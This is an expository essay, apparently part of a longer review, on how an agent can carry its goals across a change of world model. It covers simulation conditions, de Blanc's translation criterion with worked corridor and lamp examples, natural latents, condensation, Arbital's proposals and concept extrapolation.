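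This gap can exist from the start. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* chooses diamond as a goal because it seems easy to define, and imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and no rivals. Even then, the designers may not know the fundamental ontology of our universe when they write the definition. If they get it wrong, O doesn't match the world. A simulation test compares the agent's models with each other, so it can't reveal a mistake they share.

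People seem to manage with a looser version of the same arrangement. Engineers correct the clocks on navigation satellites for relativity, but nobody has had to redefine what it means to arrive on time. We use the new physics for predictions and state our goals in the old terms. An agent could do the same, but someone would still have to choose a translation map to turn predictions in the new terms into states that its goal is defined over.

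### Discoveries and the catch-all state

The main objection to N ≼ O is that it prevents the agent from discovering new possibilities. If pressing the switch can break the lamp and the old model has no broken state, O cannot match that step, so the agent must reject the new model and keep planning as if lamps could not break. This is strange for a requirement whose main attraction is caution, because the agent keeps its guarantee that pressing the switch does no damage only by ignoring evidence that it does.

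The comparison with software fails here. An engineer whose design can do something its specification excludes has found a fault in the design and can correct it. But when the world does something that an agent's model excludes, the fault is in the model, and rejecting a more accurate model does not make the world safer.

A defender could instead have the agent adopt the new model even when the test fails, but withdraw any guarantee that the failure affects. The test identifies the steps that have no match. A plan that never takes such a step in the new model keeps its guarantee, by the same proof as before, so the agent has to recheck only the other plans. This seems a sensible way to use simulation, but it gives up N ≼ O as a condition for accepting a new model.

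Another repair is to keep the condition and enlarge the old model, O, by adding a catch-all state called "something else". Any action in any state can lead to it, and every action taken there leads back to it. We also exempt it from the rule that paired states must give the same observation. The enlarged model can match the step to "broken" by moving to "something else", and match whatever follows by staying there.

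This restores the relation, but for far too many models. Any new model with familiar initial observations satisfies it, because we can pair all its later states with the catch-all. We could add a rule that a new state may be paired with the catch-all only if no ordinary old state will do. Even then, we have to decide whether the catch-all counts as bad, and either choice weakens the guarantees. If it does, every action can lead to something bad, so no plan that involves acting has a guarantee to preserve. If it doesn't, the old guarantees remain, but a press that sets fire to the house counts as harmless if the old model had no state for a fire.

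Giving the catch-all a numerical value, v, causes similar trouble. In the earlier example of De Morgan's rule, the next press lights the lamp with probability 0.75 and produces something new with probability 0.05, so it is worth 0.75 + 0.05v. The candle is still worth 0.7, so the agent prefers the switch only if v is above −1. If a cautious designer sets v at −10, a press is worth 0.25 and the agent lights the candle.

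The effect is strongest for actions the agent has never tried. Under De Morgan's rule, the first trial of any action produces something new with probability 1, so pressing an unfamiliar switch is worth −10. Even if every earlier press had lit the lamp, a press after T trials would be worth (T − 10)/(T + 1), which exceeds 0.7 only once T reaches 36, so the agent would need to see 36 successful presses before making its first. An agent that judges by worst cases would never press the switch, however good the record, because "something else" always remains a possible result.

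Such an agent avoids welcome discoveries along with harmful ones. It will not find out that a second press makes the lamp brighter, and because it doesn't experiment, it never gathers the evidence that might show its pessimism is mistaken. But with an optimistic value, such as v = 2, pressing an unfamiliar switch is worth twice as much as a lit lamp, so the agent looks for surprises, including ways to break things.

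No single value can be right for a cracked bulb, a brighter light and a house fire. The agent could wait until it discovers a new state, then take that state out of the catch-all and give it its own value. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, derives rules for such discoveries, but like Karni and Vierø's, they carry over only the utilities of outcomes that the discovery leaves unaffected, which excludes the catch-all. If the agent lets the cracked bulb keep the catch-all's value of −10, one cracked bulb cancels out the value of ten lit lamps.

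## Requiring both directions: de Blanc's two-way translation

Requiring O ≼ N leaves new states without a value, and requiring N ≼ O rules out discoveries. De Blanc asks for both directions, but only approximately. He looks for the translation that brings the two models as close as possible to simulating each other, and accepts any remaining mismatch.

### Models as matrices

De Blanc works with finite state models, whose states the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the observation may involve chance. The possible actions and observations belong to the agent's body, so they are the same in every model it considers.

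A model with n states and s possible observations consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single output matrix A. Tˣ is n × n, and each column lists the probabilities of reaching each state from one state after action x. A is s × n, and each column lists the probabilities of the observations in one state. Subscript 0 marks the old model's matrices and subscript 1 the new model's.

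The translation map φ is also a matrix. Each of its columns belongs to a new state and gives a probability to every old state. De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

- it depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states;
- if the models are isomorphic, φ is an isomorphism;
- if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

Two models are isomorphic if they differ only in the labels of their states, and an isomorphism is the one-to-one pairing of corresponding states. De Blanc concedes that an agent has no reason to exchange its model for an isomorphic one, but he treats isomorphism as a special case of near-isomorphism, which does matter.

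An isomorphism can be undone, so de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse of φ. With both maps, the agent can use either model to predict the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent translates the new state into old terms with φ, works out what the action does in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form this prediction is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. Similarly, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.

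The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If the true outcome is certain, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gave to that outcome. A probability of 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.69, and a probability of zero makes it infinite. The order of p and q matters. If a lamp lights with probability 0.75, approximating this by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.131, while approximating 0.5 by 0.75 gives 0.144.

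For two matrices, D stands for the sum of the divergences of their columns. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total of two halves:

- old predicts new: Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)
- new predicts old: Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in his paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the output terms, but the dimensions of these matrices are incompatible. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so they can't be multiplied. Observations are the same in both models, so they don't need to be translated back. This matches the paper's text, according to which A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀. The version above follows the text.

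The old-predicts-new half measures how well the old model can match the new model's steps, so it is the approximate counterpart of N ≼ O. The new-predicts-old half is likewise the counterpart of O ≼ N.

### Why one half is not enough

De Blanc expects the two models to be nearly isomorphic because both describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other. But the agent is changing models precisely because the old one described reality poorly, and even two accurate models can differ greatly in detail. The models in his own example are hardly near-isomorphic, since his temperature-keeping agent moves from a model made of atoms to one that may not contain atoms at all.

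A better reason to want both halves is that each half checks the observations of only one of the maps. The lamp example shows what goes wrong when we use one half alone. Suppose that in the old model a press gives on with probability 0.75 and off with probability 0.25, and that further presses change nothing. In N2 a press gives on, off and broken with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In N4 it gives on, unplugged and burnt out with probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The table shows the lowest value each half can reach when we minimise it alone.

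| New model | Ordinary simulation | Old predicts new | New predicts old |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (always on) | O simulates N1 | 0 | infinite |
| N2 (on, off or broken) | N2 simulates O | infinite | 0 |
| N3 (on or broken) | neither | infinite | infinite |
| N4 (on, unplugged or burnt out) | bisimulation | about 1.4 | 0 |

For N1, the old-predicts-new half reaches zero only because φ⁻¹ translates "off" as "on", so the old model's translated prediction is that the lamp always lights. Only the other half checks whether φ⁻¹ preserves observations, and it is infinite because no state of N1 looks off.

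For N2, the new-predicts-old half reaches zero only if φ translates a broken lamp as on with probability 0.5 and off with probability 0.5. The broken lamp's probability of 0.1 is then split equally, raising the probability of on to 0.75 and of off to 0.25, as in the old model. If on is worth 1 and off is worth 0, a broken lamp would inherit a utility of 0.5 only because this split reproduces the old probabilities. The old-predicts-new half rules the translation out, because a cracked bulb looks like neither a lit lamp nor an unlit one.

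With both halves included, the total for N1, N2 and N3 is infinite for every choice of maps, so the criterion cannot rank translations. The same happens whenever one model has a state with an observation that the other model can never produce. Designers could avoid the infinity by giving every observation a small probability in every state, as if the sensors were noisy. Minimising the total would then produce a translation for the broken lamp, but it would choose one that improves the predictions, regardless of how bad a broken lamp is.

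The entry of 1.4 for N4 is more surprising, because N4 and O are bisimilar. φ translates both unplugged and burnt out as off, which is harmless, but φ⁻¹ has to divide the probability of off between them. An unplugged lamp stays unplugged, yet the round trip returns it as burnt out about half the time. Each of the two states adds about 0.69 to the total. De Blanc describes his criterion as a combination of bisimulation and Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it measures distance from an isomorphism. It therefore penalizes distinctions that the old model lacks, even when they do not affect anything the agent will observe.

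### The corridor that turns out to be longer

To test the criterion, de Blanc imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth place has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

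Both models are deterministic, so each column of a transition matrix contains a single 1. In the matrix for "right", the 1 is in the row for the next place to the right, except in the last column, where it is in the row for the right end itself. The matrix for "left" is the mirror image. The output matrix has three rows, for "left end", "neither" and "right end". The middle two places of the old corridor and the middle three of the new one all give the output "neither".

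De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should still stand at the right end. One might argue, less plausibly, that it should stop one place short of it, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Any other answer would be counterintuitive.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, a method that starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, which is better than everything near it but not the best overall. His program found several. The best result from ten runs was this:

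| New place | Translation into the old corridor | Inherited utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | place 1 | 0 |
| 2 | place 2 | 0 |
| 3 | place 2 (probability 0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | place 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | place 4 | 1 |

The inherited utilities agree with intuition. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor and stays there.

This case is easy because the agent can see its goal. Only one old place looks like the right end, so the output terms alone are enough to pair it with the new right end. The designers could have avoided the crisis by writing the same goal in terms of observations. A goal in the interior is more revealing. Suppose the agent wanted to stand at the third of the four places, which was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the third place fits the first description and the fourth place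 fits the second. φ gives the third place a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent would choose to be one step from the right end. The designers may have meant that, or they may have meant two steps from the left end. They never had to specify which, because both descriptions fit the same place in the old model.

The criterion splits the new middle place almost evenly between two old places, which keeps every true result possible. If φ translated it entirely as old place 2, a step left would lead to the old left end, which φ⁻¹ translates as the new left end. But a step left from the new middle place actually leads to new place 2. The approximation would give that result a probability of zero and so incur an infinite penalty.

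The fit is still rather poor. φ⁻¹ translates old place 3 as new place 4 with probability 0.715 and as new place 3 with probability 0.283. When an agent at new place 2 steps right, it moves from place 2 to place 3 in old terms, so the translated prediction is that it most probably lands on new place 4, skipping a place. The correct answer, new place 3, gets only 0.283. Summing all the columns for the reported maps gives about 5.3 for the old-predicts-new half and about 1.6 for the new-predicts-old half. The larger model is harder to predict from the smaller one, partly because translating five places into four and back loses some information.

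De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds reasonably well for a round trip that starts in the old corridor, where each place returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. (One entry in his printed matrix for this trip, 0.137, is probably a misprint, because it makes its column add up to more than 1 and multiplying the maps gives 0.001.) But it overstates how much is recovered on a round trip that starts in the new corridor. The middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

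### Neither corridor simulates the other

Neither corridor simulates the other exactly. Suppose a relation R were a simulation in either direction and paired the two left ends. Each move has only one possible outcome, so R must also pair the places the agent reaches after each step to the right. After three steps, the agent is at the right end of the old corridor, where it sees "right end", but at the fourth of five places in the new one, where it sees "neither". Paired states must give the same observation, so R is not a simulation.

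No pair of starting places allows a simulation in either direction. From any pair, four steps to the left bring the agent to the left end of both corridors, and the same argument then applies.

In the standard worked example of an ontological crisis, the new model therefore contradicts the old one. The old model falsely predicts that three steps right from the left end lead to the right end. The new corridor does not refine the old one, unlike N4, which refines the lamp by dividing one old state into two. De Blanc's criterion can handle the contradiction only because it is approximate. It compares the models one step at a time and translates again at every step, so it never compares their predictions for the same three steps. The contradiction appears only as some inaccurate one-step predictions, which the minimisation spreads over the middle of the corridor, away from the state the agent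 cares about.

### When direction makes no difference

A single sequence of moves ruled out simulation in both directions. This was inevitable because, in models like the corridor, any simulation in one direction is also a simulation in the other.

Suppose models A and B each have one initial state, and every action in both is always available and leads to exactly one state. If B simulates A through a relation R, then R is a bisimulation. For any pair (a, b) in R, suppose an action leads from a to a′ and from b to b′. Because B simulates A, the action must lead from b to a state that R pairs with a′. It leads only to b′, so R pairs a′ with b′. The step from a to a′ therefore also matches the step from b to b′, as required for A to simulate B. The other two conditions, on observations and initial states, are the same in both directions, so the reversed pairs also form a simulation.

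The result extends to models in which each action leads to a full probability distribution, provided that simulation takes the probabilities into account. The usual definition relies on a weight function, an idea that Hasuo, in *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations II*, credits to Jonsson and Larsen. We can picture a weight function as a table with a row for each result of an action in state a and a column for each result of the same action in state b. The entries are probabilities that meet three conditions:

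- each row adds up to the probability of that result in A;
- each column adds up to the probability of that result in B;
- an entry is positive only if R pairs the two results.

B simulates A if such a table exists for every pair in R and every action, and if paired states also give each observation with the same probability. For the lamp and N4, the table assigns 0.75 to (on, on), 0.15 to (off, unplugged) and 0.10 to (off, burnt out). Swapping the table's rows and columns gives a table for the reversed relation that meets the same conditions, so if B simulates A, then A simulates B.

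This result is well established for Markov chains, which have probabilities but no choice of action. Baier, Katoen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains*, set out simulation and bisimulation for these chains in a common framework. Katoen and Noll (2009), in *Probabilistic simulation*, state that simulation is symmetric and coincides with bisimulation in a chain where every state has a next step.

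The results for the lamp change when probabilities count. The old model, O, simulates N1 in the ordinary sense, but N1 gives "on" a probability of 1 and O gives it only 0.75. The missing 0.25 would have to come from "off", which looks different from "on", so no table exists in either direction. N2 and N3 also fail in both directions, which leaves N4 as the only successor that passes in either direction, and it passes in both.

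Direction matters only if a model leaves something open, such as part of the probability. Zhang (2009), in *Decision Algorithms for Probabilistic Simulations*, gives the example of a die on which one player wins with a 1 and another with a 2. A model can give each win a probability of 1/6 and leave the remaining 2/3 unassigned. A fuller model that assigns the 2/3 to a further state simulates the first, but the first does not simulate the fuller one. The definition allows this because probability missing from the simulated model may correspond to anything in the other, which Hasuo points out is the definition's only asymmetry. A cautious agent could also leave probability unassigned. If its old model assigns 0.7 to the lamp being on and 0.2 to its being off, and leaves 0.1 unassigned, then N2, which assigns the 0.1 to a broken lamp, simulates the old model without contradicting it.

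A model may also allow several distributions for one action, as in the probabilistic automata that Zhang studies. Suppose that in the old model a press lights the lamp with a probability of either 0.75 or 0.9, with no likelihood assigned to either figure. If the agent learns that the probability is 0.9, the old model simulates the new one but not the reverse, because the new model has no distribution that matches 0.75.

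Even when every action has a certain result, direction matters if some actions may be unavailable. A lamp with a lasting switch can do everything that a lamp whose switch works only once can do, but not the reverse. Van Glabbeek shows in *The Linear Time* that one deterministic process of this kind simulates another exactly when it can perform every sequence of actions that the other can. Direction can also matter when there are several possible initial states, since one model may allow an initial state that the other lacks.

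The choice between O ≼ N and N ≼ O therefore matters for agents that reason about what can happen, such as an agent that judges plans by their worst results. If an agent instead assigns a full probability distribution to the results of every action, and the test takes account of those probabilities, requiring either direction is equivalent to requiring both.

For such an agent, an exact test would be far too strict. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, note that an infinitesimal change in one probability can destroy a bisimulation. An agent that revised its estimate for the lamp from 0.75 to 0.751 would fail the test. They compare definitions that allow a small tolerance in the probabilities, which would permit this revision. A tolerance on each step doesn't help with the corridor, though, because every step there has a probability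 of 1, so any tolerance below 1 still requires an exact match for each step. De Blanc's maps can handle the corridor because they can divide a state, treating the new middle place as partly one old place and partly another.

### How far the criterion reaches

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to open the subject, not close it. The method applies only to finite state models and becomes computationally intractable when they are large. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it does not cover an agent that acquires a camera along with its new model. He also leaves open how to treat continuous models, how to find maps efficiently between large models with internal structure, and what to do when the two models have time steps of different lengths. Refinement mappings handle that last case by allowing steps that change nothing, but his criterion has no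 such allowance.

De Blanc uses the criterion only to choose a translation, not to decide whether to accept the new model, which he assumes the agent already believes. He suggests that programmers might write a utility function for one model they understand and, before switching the agent on, have it translated into every other model the agent might adopt. Turning the criterion into a conservativeness condition would require a limit on how large the remaining sum may be, and it is hard to see where to set one. The sum grows with the number of states and actions. It also gives every state the same weight, so a bad prediction about a place the agent will never visit counts as much as one about the place where it spends its time. Nor does the sum depend on the utility function, so the corridor's total is about 6.9 whether the agent wants to stand at the right end, where the translation is clear,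 or in the middle, where it is not. Even a total of zero may leave the goal undecided, since a model that is its own mirror image has more than one isomorphism.

De Blanc also raises an alternative that would not require translating between two complete models. Programmers could specify a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise from those to the rest.

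## Requiring neither: carrying over the concepts that matter

De Blanc suggests assigning utilities to only some of a model's states, which drops the assumption that a goal needs the whole model. His corridor example supports going further. Neither of its two models simulates the other, yet the agent can easily carry its goal across because the goal uses only one concept, the right end, and both models contain it.

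A simulation test, by contrast, can fail because of a mistake that has nothing to do with the goal. Suppose the temperature-keeping agent believes that a certain star looks white through a telescope, then learns that it looks red. If each model allows only one of the colours, neither simulates the other, even though the star's colour doesn't affect the temperature of a room. A large model contains many such mistakes, so most real improvements would fail the test. The alternative is to require neither O ≼ N nor N ≼ O, and to check only whether the concepts in the goal carry over to the new model.

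### Natural latents

An agent often can't observe the things its goal is about. For example, it infers the temperature of a gas from a thermometer or from the way particles move. Temperature is then a latent variable, which a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be sure that a model it has never seen can express one of the agent's latent variables. They describe two agents with different models, but their result applies equally to one agent before and after a change of model.

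Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations to which both models assign the same probabilities, such as detailed measurements of two separate portions of a gas. A latent variable Λ of the old model is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once the agent knows Λ, X₁ gives it no further information about X₂, or the reverse;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any one portion of the gas is enough to estimate it precisely, and once the agent knows the temperature, the exact movements in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in another. The position of a single atom fails the redundancy condition, because measuring a different portion doesn't reveal it.

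Suppose the new model has a latent variable Λ′ that also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the agent can guarantee Λ is a function of Λ′, whatever Λ′ turns out to be, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

The exact case has a short proof. If Λ is natural, redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of Λ′ determines the value of Λ. For the converse, the new model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Λ can be a function of that variable only if X₁ determines Λ. The same argument with X₂ gives the other half of redundancy.

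The proof also shows how to find the function. The agent takes a value of the new variable, works out which measurements of the first portion that value allows, and applies f₁ to any one of them. So the temperature-keeping agent can estimate the temperature of a quantum state from the measurements it expects, just as it did before.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. So the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

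The theorem guarantees only that the new variable determines the old one. The new variable may contain much more, and the theorem does not cover whether the agent should care about the extra detail. Carrying over a goal still requires this direction, because it lets the agent assign old utilities to new states, as de Blanc's φ does. If the new variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other.

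The main objection is to the assumption that the models agree about X₁ and X₂. In the lamp example, the two observations are the light on the ceiling and the light in the window, and the latent variable is whether the lamp is on. In N4, where a lamp can be off in two ways, the new states still determine whether it is on. But if the agent learns that a failing bulb can flicker, the ceiling can be lit at one moment and the window dark at the next. The old model gave that combination a probability of zero, so the theorem no longer applies. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the models need to agree only about these two observations and may disagree about everything else, including the star. That is an advantage over simulation, but it doesn't help when the agent was wrong about the evidence that defined its concept.

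Other goals concern things that leave no repeated traces. Someone may want to own an original painting rather than a perfect copy, even though no two independent measurements would tell them apart. For such goals, the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible successor model, but the model the agent actually adopts may still contain the concept. The condition can therefore be stricter than necessary for a particular change of model.

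### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observations in question, but most goals involve several concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers models with many latent variables, each relevant to some of the observations.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects, so that a visitor who asks about both doesn't get the same material twice. The notebooks correspond to latent variables,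 and the questions to the variables that the agent wants to explain.

A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same material must approximately correspond. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) sums this up by saying that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data, and that agents that divide the data up well enough will agree on it. In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. They put the natural latent in a notebook with every tag and each observation in its own notebook, which gives a condensation.

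For an agent changing models, the theory offers more than natural latents do, because it covers a whole hierarchy of concepts and the correspondence runs in both directions. But it requires both models to be well organised, whereas Wentworth and Lorell require only that the new variable mediate between the observations.

Some material has no good condensation. Suppose the three questions are whether one coin landed heads, whether a second coin did, and whether the two match. No two answers share any information, so each needs its own one-bit notebook. A visitor who asks all three questions then gets three bits, although two would be enough, since any two answers imply the third. Removing the third notebook and deriving its answer from the first two would save that bit, but a visitor who asks only whether the coins match would then get two bits instead of one.

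Even where good condensations exist, their concepts may not match one to one. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) considers a random walk, in which a position moves one step up or down at a time. The walk can be modeled by recording the position at a cut point, then at a cut point within each part, and so on. Two people who choose different cut points get different variables, but a few of one person's variables nearly determine each of the other's. That is enough to carry over a goal, because a utility function can take several new variables as inputs. Eisenstat says the theory still needs less artificial examples.

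Condensation doesn't remove the need for prior agreement either. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, points out that both theories start from a few variables that the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, instead use the differences between classes of data. They prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough, and some of them if the diversity is only partial. Identifying some of the concepts might be enough for an agent whose goal uses few of them.

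### Finding the same thing in the new model

An agent could keep a method for finding the thing it cares about, rather than a definition of it, and reuse that method in each new model. Arbital discusses two such methods for the diamond maximiser. The agent could search for a structure that fits a description, such as units that each contain six of each of three kinds of part and bind to four other units in a tetrahedron. Or it could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Neither method is defined in terms of the old model's basic atoms.

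Both searches need an interpretable model. AIXI's hypotheses can be any computer programs that predict its observations, and such a program need not contain anything recognisable as a diamond or a cause. Arbital therefore proposes limiting the agent to models in a language with explicit causes and categories, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables influence one another from one time step to the next. The language can still be general enough to explain any observations, but this generality means the best model might be a network that runs some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside that program.

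A picture of a diamond also has many causes, including the camera and the photographer. Arbital advises that the agent ask its programmers which cause they mean. But the agent has to find the programmers in its new model too, and if it knew them as things made of carbon atoms, it faces the same problem again. There is also a security risk, because a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent to make whatever it chooses the most probable cause of the agent's observations.

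A commenter on the entry objects that the diamond example makes the problem look stranger than it is, since nobody would define "programmer" in terms of a fixed physics. An agent would learn the word from its observations, and whatever method it used the first time should work again when its physics changes. This seems right for clear cases, but a change of model also produces unclear ones, like carbon-14 for the diamond maximiser. Arbital compares these to chimpanzees. Once we see minds as made of parts, we notice that some animals have only some of the parts of a person. Any new definition of "person" in terms of those parts then implies something about how much chimpanzees matter, and past uses of the word don't settle that.

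Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a default rule: if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes over X's value. Its example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might conclude that there is no real heat to value, but the article argues that this doesn't follow from physics alone and also requires the value judgement that heat matters only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. The diamond maximiser that could only consider classical atoms behaved as if it held a similar view about carbon. Because it gave universes made of quarks a probability of zero, it acted as it would have if it had believed in them but valued them all equally.

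The rule is harder to apply if the old concept combined different things. If the species had also counted the heat of chili peppers as warmth, it would have to decide whether both kinds still matter. The old concept may also refer to nothing. Suppose the species had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. The closest real thing to caloric might be electricity, which isn't what the species wanted. Arbital suggests going back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attaching that to the motion of particles. An artificial agent may have no earlier liking to go back to. If its designers wrote its utility function in terms of caloric, the reason for that choice is known only to them.

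It isn't always clear when to go back. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public air. She could extend her theory to atoms, or return to her feelings about ownership and start again. Consistency doesn't help her choose. An agent that stopped valuing warmth altogether would be as consistent as one that values moving particles, and neither would have a reason to become the other. Arbital's argument concedes this and is addressed to people who are still undecided. The argument gives designers a sensible starting point, but they would still have to tell an agent when to depart from it.

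### Giving values to events

The translation problem arises because a utility function applies to complete states of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that rational agents don't need such a function. He prefers Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "the lamp is on". Events combine through "and", "or" and "not", but the framework doesn't assume that they are built from complete worlds; perhaps the agent can always describe an event in more detail.

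One of Demski's reasons concerns an agent that gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program evaluating a complete world would have to search an endless record of days for a push, and if there were none, it would never finish. An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will eventually push the button, and it can revise that probability each day.

The values have to fit the agent's probabilities. If A and B cannot both happen,

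V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is probability and V is value. The value of an event is thus the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

This works well for refining changes. In the old lamp model, "off" has a value of 0. N4 divides it into "unplugged" (probability 0.15) and "burnt out" (probability 0.10). The agent can keep the value of "off" and choose any values for the parts whose probability-weighted average is 0. Both could be 0, or "unplugged" could be worth 0.2 and "burnt out" −0.3. The agent can start to care about the difference without changing any verdict it could reach using the old model.

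Later learning can upset this arrangement. Suppose the agent keeps the values 0.2 and −0.3 but finds that four in five of the lamps that are off have burnt out. The value of "off" falls to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.2. The agent likes each possibility as much as before, but the value of "off" has changed because V combines what the agent wants with what it believes. A conservativeness condition for events would have to separate the two. A defender could hold fixed the values of the most detailed events the agent can describe, but those events are the states of its current model, so the problem of translating states would return.

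The framework also doesn't give a value to the broken lamp in N2, because the old model gave a broken lamp zero probability. Events with zero probability drop out of the formula, so their values can be anything.

In a review published with Demski's post, the reviewer agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem for the usual view, but finds only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would need to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the values of those events. If the language refers to classical atoms, an event such as "these atoms form a diamond" is no easier to carry into quantum physics than a state. Demski hopes to supply part of the answer from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer doubts that the post shows this can work, and also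 points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps the utility function and changes how the agent calculates expected values.

### Preferences about how to extend a goal

When a concept could continue in several ways, an agent needs a way to choose among them. Stuart Armstrong calls this task concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, he describes how a model "splinters" when the features that define a goal no longer occur together. The concept of energy had one clear successor in relativity. Temperature has at least two: a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. An agent whose goal is to keep a room warm has to choose between them on a damp day, when people in the room may feel warmer or colder than the thermometer reading suggests.

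Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark for such cases. The training pictures show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad", so a system could learn to classify them by either the face or the word. Later pictures pair the faces and words differently. The system should detect this change and produce several candidates for what it was trained to classify.

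Armstrong gives the example of training pictures that show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People immediately see two features that could tell the two kinds apart, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also work, so there are hundreds of candidates. New pictures narrow them down, even without labels. If some show a 0 above a 1, the top digit and the bottom digit are the candidates worth considering. The agent can therefore learn from the new model which distinctions it has to decide about, but not how to decide.

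Natural latents don't help with the faces. In the training pictures, the expression and the word each determine whether a picture is a happy one, so "happy" is a natural latent over the two. In the later pictures, the word may not match the expression, so the old and new models make different predictions about these observations. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the predictions to be the same.

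A reader of de Blanc's paper proposed choosing between candidates with a prior over utility functions, which expresses preferences about how to extend preferences. The agent considers only functions that preserve each old state's utility as the average over the new states that correspond to it. This allows utility to vary gradually where a simple translation map would make it jump. Among these functions, the agent picks the one with the highest prior. The prior might favour:

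- smoothness, so that states one action apart have similar utilities;
- symmetry, so that if exchanging some states leaves the effects of every action unchanged, it leaves their utilities unchanged too;
- simplicity, so that a short and fast program can calculate the utilities.

These preferences don't need translating themselves, because they refer only to states and actions in general, so the agent can apply them to any model. For the same reason, they don't depend on what a state is like. A press leads from the waiting lamp to the broken one, so a preference for smoothness would move the broken lamp's utility closer to the waiting lamp's, however dangerous the broken glass is.

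More specific preferences have to come from the designers. Suppose an agent avoids gambles with one resource and then discovers a second. Its old goal doesn't determine whether it should be equally careful with the second, and two designers could give opposite answers without either misreading the goal. If designers don't consider the question, their agent may behave in ways they didn't expect.

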